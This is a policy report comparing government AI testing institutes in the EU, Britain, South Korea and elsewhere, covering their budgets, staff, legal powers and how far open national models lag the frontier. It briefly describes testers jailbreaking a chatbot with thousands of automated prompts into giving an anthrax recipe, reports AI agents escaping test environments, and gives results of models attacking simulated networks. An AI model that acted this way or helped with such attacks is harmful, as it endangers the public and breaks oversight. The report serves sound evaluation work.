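The number of testers is harder to defend than the ratio. If the institute's evaluation team grew by the same 36 percent as the budget, it would go from six people to eight. They would have to test a frontier model that the minister hopes will rival Mythos, the two finalists, a security model that looks for software weaknesses, and whatever foreign models they can get. Japan's plan to reach 200 people is much closer to the number needed, if it has hired them.

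At the October audit, member of parliament Lee Ju-hee accused the ministry of pressing only the accelerator on AI, and the ministry said it would announce safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The frontier programme is due to start three months later, which leaves little time to recruit people who can test what it builds.

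## European public language models and the EU AI Office

European governments fund their own language models, as South Korea and Japan do, but the European Commission holds most of the power to make a developer submit a model for testing. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it and order the developer to withdraw it. The British, Korean and Japanese institutes have no comparable powers. However, most of the models European taxpayers fund are probably too small to trigger the duties that involve testing for danger.

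### The public models

The table shows where the main projects stood at the end of 2025. Some may have released newer versions since.

| Model | Public funder | Parameters | Build method | Main release by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | European Commission, with the partners' own money | Several sizes planned | From scratch | Main models still to come |
| ALIA (Spain) | Spanish government | 40 billion | From scratch | January 2025 |
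| SOOFI (Germany) | Federal economy ministry | About 100 billion planned | From scratch | None |
| Minerva (Italy) | National research programme, with EU recovery money | Up to 7 billion | From scratch | November 2024 |
| PLLuM (Poland) | Digital affairs ministry | 8 to 70 billion | Further training of Mistral and Llama models | February 2025 |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | Economic affairs ministry | Not established | From scratch | None |
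| Apertus (Switzerland) | Federal technology institutes and national supercomputing centre | 8 and 70 billion | From scratch | September 2025 |

These European projects are small by the South Korean government's standards. OpenEuroLLM, a three-year consortium of 20 universities, research centres and companies, has a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the European Commission. The German government announced about €20 million for SOOFI, and the Dutch government announced €13.5 million for GPT-NL.

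PLLuM is the only model in the table built on another developer's model. Denmark and Bulgaria also built on models from the French company Mistral, and Greece built Krikri on Llama. But *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found no new Mistral-based national model between PLLuM's announcement and the end of 2025. European builders increasingly trained from scratch that year. Nearly all these builders also publish their weights or intend to. Of the 50 language-model projects then in the Sovereign AI Index, 43 had open weights or had promised them.

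In October 2025 the Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring leading European developers together. It also wants "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where these developers could train very large models. It is unclear how far either plan has got. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, has called for a publicly funded "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. An unnamed EU official described building Europe's own technology as a way to gain influence over AI safety, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

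CFG had proposed a CERN for AI in 2024 for nearly the opposite reason. It thought such a scientific body could take over risk assessment from the AI Office and leave the Office to enforce the law. Whether a European frontier laboratory would narrow or widen the testing gap depends on which of these two purposes it is given.

### Which models the AI Office supervises

Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties under the AI Act, wherever it is based. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Public laboratories count as developers, as companies do. Apertus, a Swiss model, falls under the Act when its makers offer it in the EU, although Switzerland is not a member state.

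The duties that concern weapons and cyberattacks apply only to models with "systemic risk". Developers must tell the Commission about these models, test them (including by trying to break them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities justify doing so.

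The Office's authority over finished products is narrower than its authority over models. It supervises a chatbot or other AI system when the same company made both the system and the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems. If a Spanish hospital builds a tool on ALIA, a Spanish authority supervises the tool, while the Office supervises ALIA.

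### What it can do to a developer

The Office usually starts by holding technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as the "first tool of choice". The Office intends to continue these discussions now that it has compulsory powers.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the steps the Act allows if talks with a developer fail. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through a programming interface or even the source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. It can also start an evaluation after its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, warns of a systemic risk. Article 93 then lets the Commission require the developer to reduce a risk,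 restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

A developer who breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. For a university with a small public grant, a €15 million fine could exceed the cost of the model.

A recall would do much less to an open-weight model, because downloaded copies would stay in use.

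### Why most public models probably escape a danger test

The main reason is the computation threshold of 10^25 operations. Apertus is one of the largest models in the table, and its training used less than that. ALIA and Minerva are smaller still. The Act therefore does not presume systemic risk in any of the models already released. SOOFI could come closer to the threshold, depending on its design and how much text its developers use.

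Polish developers can also avoid the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models by adapting an existing model. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training a Llama or Mistral model further on Polish text takes far less than that. Any duties for the original model stay with Meta or Mistral, and neither company has to check what the Polish training changed.

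The Act's threshold determines which developers must do the danger tests, whatever licence they use, so a closed model of the same size would escape the tests too. The Act's exemption for open-source models only lifts some documentation duties from developers who publish their weights under a free licence. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. It also does not cover models whose licence forbids commercial use, which probably excludes some versions of PLLuM.

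ALIA, Minerva and PLLuM came out before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply. Until then, the AI Office cannot enforce even the documentation duties against them.

The Office could still examine a public model. It can evaluate a smaller model for compliance when the developer's documents are inadequate, but that developer's duties concern documentation and copyright, so the evaluation would have little reason to cover pathogens. A more promising route is for the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk. It would need evidence that the model was unusually capable, which someone would first have to get by testing it, so a small model with one dangerous skill could easily go unnoticed.

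The threshold may still be right. If dangerous abilities appear only in models trained with much more computation, exempting ALIA saves everyone time. The Commission would still have an awkward role with OpenEuroLLM, which it partly funds and also supervises. The AI Office has units for promoting AI excellence and innovation as well as a safety unit. If the Frontier AI Initiative produces a model above the threshold, the Commission could have to decide whether to fine a project it had launched.

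### The staff in Brussels

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the most detailed staff figures, from a Commission official in July. The Office had 145 people, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other counts differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an earlier parliamentary answer that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Another figure in circulation, 125, is for the whole Office and is probably older.

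The safety unit has about 38 people, compared with six evaluators in South Korea and, according to Korean press reports, 34 in the United States. These figures overstate the EU's relative testing capacity because the safety unit also has to read companies' reports, hold discussions with them and prepare legal action, while a pure testing institute can leave most of that to others. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have 76 people. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

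Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office still lacked a lead scientific adviser long after the application deadline. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, whose role includes model testing. Transformer also found job advertisements offering between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Low pay makes recruitment harder, but the unit had still attracted people from Google and from Britain's institute.

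### Buying in the expertise

The Office also hires outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six parts. Five cover particular risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social harms. The sixth covers evaluating AI agents.

A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the weapons contract. FAR.AI's partners include SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) describes three years of work. The group will first hold workshops with the Office on how someone might use a model to make a weapon, and at what point the risk becomes unacceptable. It will then develop tests for those scenarios and run them on frontier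 models to see how much they help people who want to do harm. It will also brief the Commission on new models and on better ways to draw out their abilities.

This is much closer to a real dangerous-capability evaluation than anything the Emirati laboratory has announced. The winner of the cyber contract is harder to identify, which matters because recent incidents have mostly involved hacking.

Funding for the six contracts is modest. If they all run for three years, as the weapons contract does, they cost about €3 million a year, or an average of €500,000 per subject. Testing whether novices can do laboratory work with a model's help could use up a large part of one subject's yearly funding.

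They also allow a rough spending ratio for the EU. The Commission's €20.6 million for OpenEuroLLM comes to about €6.9 million a year over three years, a little over twice the yearly cost of the outside evaluators. That ratio is much smaller than those for South Korea, but it leaves out the salaries of the Office's own testers and the supercomputers on which Europeans train their models. CNAS's Index lists a budget of $97.1 million for just one planned computing centre in Spain, intended mainly for health research. The outside evaluators will spend their time on frontier models, so the ratio doesn't show that anyone has paid to test OpenEuroLLM.

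### What the Office has done so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent testing and how developers monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in the informal discussions. Most of the known recipients were therefore asked about copyright and transparency.

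In November, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies reported incidents, but Brussels had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, at the time, the Office was still analysing the answers to its August requests.

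Other EU bodies have begun hands-on testing. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It had waited months for access, partly because of the American export controls. An EU official conceded to AFP that this could happen again. The EU can fine Anthropic for refusing access, but a fine would do little to secure it if the US government has forbidden the company to grant it.

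Open-weight models don't present this problem. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones. It is unclear whether the European ones include any public model. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models but has declined to give details.

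### France, Germany and Brussels

France announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025. INESIA is a partnership of existing bodies and has no legal status of its own. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it jointly. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE and a government team that analyses digital platforms. INESIA brings together experts in computer attacks and in designing fair tests, but they still work for four separate organisations.

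Germany's new institute likewise draws on existing agencies. But France is itself a member of the Network, while Germany is represented only through the EU.

Under the AI Act, neither institute can order a developer to hand over a general-purpose model, because that power belongs to the Commission. They can study models, advise their governments and share expertise with the Commission. They can also test anything a developer gives them willingly, and a public developer has few good reasons to refuse. Germany's economy ministry could make testing by the new institute a condition of its funding for SOOFI, without waiting for the Commission to decide that the model posed a systemic risk.

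The division of work could easily leave public models such as SOOFI and ALIA untested by any government body. The EU AI Office concentrates on the largest models, national authorities on finished products, and the new institutes on threats to national security. Each might have some interest in public models, but too little to test them.

### Does Europe regulate more than it can examine?

Benifei thinks the Office's staffing is far below what the risks require, and the record so far partly supports him. The Office has sent dozens of requests, but no evaluation of its own has become public. Chloé Touzet, an analyst at SaferAI, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few developers of the most capable models. SaferAI is one of the Office's contractors, so it knows the work but has an interest in how the Office does it.

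In the Commission's defence, its powers were only three months old in November, and careful evaluation takes time. It also has more testers than many countries, as well as ENISA and the Joint Research Centre. Some of its reluctance may be political, which hiring another hundred engineers wouldn't change. The EU official told AFP that Brussels might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology.

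Europe is broadly better at regulating frontier models than at examining them, and it lacks access and political will as much as staff. For its own public models, almost the reverse is true. The Joint Research Centre could download ALIA or Apertus and test it without asking permission, but the law doesn't require anyone to test either for dangers.

Outside contractors fill part of the staffing gap. A contractor can hire weapons specialists without following EU pay scales. SecureBio had already won similar work from the American centre (SecureBio, 2026), so the Commission did not have to wait for it to learn the job. The tender also calls for evaluation tools private to the Commission, according to AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*. Private tests are harder for developers to train their models on, and the Office can keep using the tests after the contract ends.

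But a contractor cannot decide to restrict a model. Someone at the Office has to know which tests to order, whether the contractor tried hard enough, and whether a bad result will stand up in court against a large company's lawyers. Without capable staff of its own, the Office would rely on its contractors much as governments without testers rely on AI companies. Contractors are also scarce. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified for frontier models as even thinner than the Office's own staff, and SecureBio's two government customers show how quickly demand can converge on the same people.

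Contracted expertise can replace staff for specialist questions, especially those about weapons, as long as the Office keeps enough engineers to check the answers. It could also make testing public models fairly cheap. Once FAR.AI's group has built its tests, the Commission would only have to ask for the automated ones to be run on ALIA or OpenEuroLLM, and running them should cost much less than building them did.

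### The records for the EU and Switzerland

"None found" and "not established" have the same meanings here as in the Korean and Japanese records. The EU column covers EU institutions, not those of member states.

| | European Union | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Testing body | AI Office, within the Commission, which also funds OpenEuroLLM; ENISA and the Joint Research Centre test models too | Not established |
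| Technical staff | 38 in the AI safety unit (July 2026), most with technical backgrounds; not all are testers | Not established |
| Yearly budget for testing | Total not established; outside contracts worth about €3 million a year if all run for three years | Not established |
| Legal powers | Can demand information and access, evaluate models, order restrictions or withdrawal, and fine developers | Swiss powers not established; the EU's AI Act applies to Apertus when its makers offer it in the EU |
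| Access to models | Can compel access since August 2026, though American export controls can get in the way; ENISA has tested Mythos 5 | Apertus has open weights; access to foreign frontier models not established |
| Network membership | Yes | No |
| Published danger tests of its own public model | None found | Not established |

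## Britain, Canada, Singapore, India and Australia

Britain founded its testing institute in November 2023 and set up a unit to back British AI companies in November 2025, the opposite order from most countries with national models. Canada, Singapore, India and Australia also have institutes, but there is much less evidence about what they do.

### What Britain spends on testing

Britain's AI Security Institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding and roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express. In its annual report to March 2026, Britain's technology department, DSIT (2026), says the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. Korean reporters put Britain's staff at 200, probably using a broader count.

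The £360 million covers several years. The institute started with £100 million, according to the blog hey.paris. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the institute's 2025 grant at £240 million and its yearly budget at about £66 million.

The American centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year. At the exchange rate above, Britain spends nearly nine times as much each year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a lower funding ratio, almost six to one, and reports that Britain has more than three times the staff. Comparing the full £360 million with one year of CAISI's funding would give a ratio of 48, which is misleading because the British total covers more than one year.

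The Indian Express describes some of the testing this money funds. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. Testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT. They pass such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. Developers don't tell the institute how they train their best models, so it has to test them largely from the outside.

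The institute also released Inspect, an open-source testing platform, in 2024. Inspect comes with more than 100 ready-made evaluations, and several other national institutes use it. It saves small institutes a lot of engineering, but they still need people who can interpret the results.

### Ten million dollars in Washington

CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports on a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks it will need closer to $100 million, which is roughly what Britain already spends. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, agreed at a July hearing that CAISI would benefit from more resources. He said good evaluators are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in private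 companies.

CAISI has problems besides funding. Transformer reports that its technical staff are widely considered among the strongest in Washington, yet they played only a peripheral part in the decision to block Mythos and Fable. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, Transformer found several vulnerability discoveries credited to the British institute and none to CAISI.

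Neither body can stop a release, but the British one has more influence, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

### Britain's turn to building

In a speech in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, called for a "decisive move" towards backing British technology companies. According to DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, she defined AI sovereignty as reducing over-dependence in a few priority areas while still using the best foreign technology. She wanted Britain to supply things that other countries can't do without. That points more towards chips, where Britain has the designer Arm, than towards a national chatbot.

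The £1.1 billion plan that followed in June fits this. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* calls it a sovereignty plan, but its official name is the AI Hardware Plan. According to DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £750 million, including £400 million for chips, is for a national supercomputer due in 2030. Up to £150 million more will go into a fund, led by Silicon Valley investors, for British hardware companies. The plan doesn't pay for a national model, though the supercomputer could one day train one.

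Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support AI companies. Its fund typically takes stakes of £1 million to £10 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The largest of these is slightly less than the Dutch government announced for GPT-NL. The AI minister has also offered open-source developers funding for computer access, according to Saran's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (2026). These schemes can support British models, and CNAS credits Britain with a working model programme, but there is no obvious British counterpart to Falcon or the Korean contest.

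The best-known British project is private. Cosine, a start-up, plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign from scratch and have it in use by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a “sovereign” AI*. City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* lists Lloyds, NatWest and other large companies among its supporters. It also calls Lumen a frontier model, which is a bold description because those companies had just signed up to help design it. It is unclear whether the government is paying for any of the project. If it isn't, Lumen is not a national model in the sense used here.

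In November 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a closer candidate, a medium-sized open-weight British model.

### Would the institute test a British model?

It is not clear whether the AI Security Institute would test either model. There is a strong case for testing the Turing model before its weights are public, and the government could make early access a condition of any funding.

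Cosine could ask the institute for help evaluating Lumen. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, is offering AI companies the institute's expertise for independent evaluation. A sensible first test would be of Lumen's hacking ability, since cybersecurity is one of its planned uses.

The institute could still easily make a medium-sized British model its lowest priority. It focuses on the most advanced models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn against overstretching its technical staff.

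The institute also has a conflict of interest, because it belongs to the same department as the Sovereign AI Unit. If the unit paid for the Turing model, one minister would answer for both the builders and the testers, as in South Korea. Britain has taken more care over ties to private companies. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the institute.

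### The autumn Budget and Britain's ratio

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The government didn't say how many years the money covers. The same sum would fund CAISI, the American centre, for sixteen years at its current budget.

*Budget Bytes*, a summary by the industry association techUK, counts over £415 million in the Budget for AI security and £140 million for sovereign AI. Less than a third of the security money is for the institute, so Britain is not putting three times as much into testing as into building. Another £165 million is for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and the rest is for cyber defence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also mentions £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents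 with rogue AI agents, which is useful but happens only after something has gone wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the laboratory's public funding. Another part of the British government, not the laboratory, evaluates those models, and it now has one more reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

The table sets various British sums for building against the institute's money.

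| Comparison | Building | Testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hardware plan against one year of the institute | £1.1 billion | £66 million | 17 |
| Hardware plan spread over four years | £275 million a year | £66 million a year | 4 |
| New Budget money for sovereign AI against new money for the institute | £140 million | £120 million | 1.2 |
| New money for the Sovereign AI Fund alone | £60 million | £120 million | 0.5 |

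The four years are an assumption based on the supercomputer's due date. The last two rows assume that the new sums on both sides cover the same period.

These figures are upper limits rather than true spending ratios, because none of the building money is set aside for a model. Even the inflated 17 in the first row is only about a tenth of the 172 for South Korea's frontier programme. Britain's ratio is low partly because it tests a lot and partly because it has built little. It would rise quickly if the government paid for a large model and kept the institute's budget the same.

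### Australia's late start

Australia became a founding member of the Network in November 2024 but did not announce its own institute until a year later.

The Australian government committed A$29.9 million to its AI Safety Institute. Job adverts quoted on Hey.paris before the institute opened were for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. Dangerous-capability evaluations cover these subjects, so Australia evidently wanted the institute to do more than write guidance. The institute opened in 2026, but no dangerous-capability evaluations of its own have been found.

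Hey.paris also discusses the purpose of such an institute in a country that develops no frontier models. A foreign model may have been on sale elsewhere for months before it reaches Australian ministries, and the blog describes testing it then as "less prevention than documentation". That is a little harsh, since a ministry can still decline to buy a model that does badly. But the Australian institute has no local laboratory to visit, and the blog suggests that it specialise, for example in testing methods for countries that import their AI.

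### Canada, Singapore and India

The Indian Express lists Canada, Singapore and India among the countries with institutes similar to Britain's, but it doesn't distinguish institutes that test models for danger from those that give out research grants, write guidance or coordinate universities.

Singapore has the best evidence of actual testing, because it ran the joint exercise that produced the first detailed public report from South Korea's institute. Singapore's main national model is SEA-LION.

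India's best-known model efforts are BharatGen and Sarvam, but whether its institute has tested either for danger is not established.

Canada supports Cohere, a private company. The Canadian government doesn't own Cohere's models and would have to ask for access to them, so its position is closer to Britain's with its start-ups than to Abu Dhabi's with Falcon. It is also not established whether Canada has made access a condition of its support.

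### Ukraine and Kazakhstan

Ukraine has chosen Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for its national model. A Ukrainian foreword to a report by the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, explains the choice by saying that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer". It also argues that governments need to see inside the AI they use in defence and health care, and that open source makes this possible.

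Ukraine isn't in the Network or on CEPA's list of countries with newer institutes, though it may have testers inside its security services. Google's tests of Gemma don't cover the adaptation layer, and no foreign institute has a particular reason to examine that layer.

Kazakhstan has even less to go on, because outsiders can't download and test the proprietary Chinese model that its own reportedly builds on.

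### The country records

"None found" and "not established" mean the same as in the earlier records.

| | Britain | Canada | Singapore | India | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | AI Security Institute, in the department that also backs AI companies | Has an institute; danger testing not established | Existing organisation; has run a joint test with South Korea | Institute announced January 2025; danger testing not established | Institute opened in 2026; hired for danger testing |
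| Technical staff | Over 100 (March 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Yearly budget for testing | About £66 million, before the new £120 million | Not established | Not established | Not established | A$29.9 million in all; period not established |
| Legal powers | Can't compel access or stop a release | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
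| Access to models | Early access by voluntary agreement with the main developers | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Network membership | Yes, as coordinator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Published danger tests of its own national model | None found | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### What Britain had that others didn't

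Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and top talent. Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023, heard that progress was surprising even them, and announced the institute that November. An early start can't fully explain its success, because the United States announced its own institute the same month and Japan opened one three months later, and neither has kept up.

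Pay helped the British institute recruit. It offers staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, well above the salaries that the EU AI Office has advertised. Even so, many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". CAISI has also attracted very good people, but it can't afford many of them on $10 million.

Britain's institute has unusually close links with the country's security agencies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was a senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Such agencies know things about real weapons and attacks that no AI company does. Bradley credits the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five English-speaking countries, for the institute's strong relationship with Washington, but the White House still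 interrupted the institute's early access to American models for 17 days in the autumn.

Britain may also have benefited from having few major AI companies of its own to protect. Its leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American owner, so a bad test result embarrasses a foreign company more than a British ministry. Having no national champion makes it easier to publish bad results, but a government still has to fund the testers. Australia has no frontier developer at all and has spent far less than Britain on testing.

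Steady spending on technical staff best explains the differences. Britain has repeatedly increased funding for its institute, under prime ministers from both main parties, while CAISI's budget stayed flat and the White House changed its leadership at will. The British government had few investments in AI companies for most of that time. It is now buying stakes in them through the department that runs the institute, so the next few years will show whether it still wants to hear about problems with models made by companies it partly owns.

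## Whether national models behind the frontier need dangerous-capability testing

None of the country records so far contains a published danger test of a national model. That matters less if, as people who would build first argue, a weak model adds little to what attackers can already do. Their argument has four steps:

1. The national model is weaker than the frontier models.
2. Anyone can already download open-weight models that are at least as capable.
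3. Someone planning an attack would use one of those instead, so releasing the national model adds little risk.
4. Few people can test for danger, and they should spend their time on models that do add risk.

The argument doesn't require the national model to be harmless, as long as attackers already have something as capable. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2025 about its open-weight model, gpt-oss, but only after testing it. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well. A ministry that hasn't made a similar comparison is only assuming that its model would give attackers nothing new.

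### Where national models stand

Two indexes place many models on a common scale. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines hard tests, including science questions and command-line tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a similar overall measure.

Scores for national models are easiest to find in South Korea. According to Lee's report on the August round of the Korean contest, Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The science ministry said this was tenth in the world and the best score outside the United States and China. The three models that survived the round, K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2 and Solar Open2, all scored above 31, but the ministry did not give their individual scores.

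*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) lists mid-June scores of 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 51 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The comparison with Motif 3 is rough because Artificial Analysis revises its index and the ministry didn't say which version it used. If the versions were close, Motif 3 had 78 percent of the frontier score and was four points behind GLM-5.2. The Korean project's target of 95 percent of the frontier score would have meant a score of 57.

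All four Korean models were therefore behind the frontier, and a somewhat stronger open model, GLM-5.2, was already available. But its four-point lead over Motif 3 is small for a general index, and Motif 3 could easily be ahead in some fields. The ministry has also dropped Motif from the contest, so it can no longer make dangerous-capability testing a condition of further support for Motif.

Falcon, ALLaM, ALIA and Apertus have no established position on either index. They are probably further behind, since most of their builders weren't trying to match the best models. According to Stanford FSI, domestic projects tend to build cheaper, multilingual models for markets that the big developers serve badly.

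### How far open models lag

Researchers measure the lag by looking up when a closed model first reached an open model's score. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

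In the same month, the American testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated a longer lag of about eight months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI used different tests and judged only one model, while Epoch averaged over the best open models from several months.

The British institute published its first figures on hacking in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Overall, the institute estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, a smaller gap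 than the 6 to 10 months it estimated for open models released between January and September 2025.

The narrowing may not have lasted. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's cyber index to place GLM-5.3, by then the best open model for hacking, six to seven months behind the frontier.

AISI has good reason to warn against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, because the lag varies even within hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro kept up with Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a frontier model for hacking when it came out. At judging furniture assembly from photographs, open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. None of these results measures the lag for biological weapons.

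All these lags are for the best open models, most of them Chinese. A national model that scores below them is further behind.

A short lag makes it more likely that a national model is redundant, because strong free models arrive sooner. It also makes being behind the frontier less reassuring, because the ability needed to break into a badly defended hospital's network doesn't rise as the frontier advances. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a report for Epoch, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3, which was half a year behind the frontier, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

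### A simulated attack as a worked example

One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). If open models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, one should have finished it between August and November.

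An open model reached that point slightly early. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed.

Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts but was still behind the leading American models. It reached step 17 on average, while they reached step 28.5, and the best two finished in six and seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

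But an attacker may not need a reliable model. If the true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Attempts can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In a real company, nine failed break-ins might well alert someone, whereas The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also deliberately left a way in.

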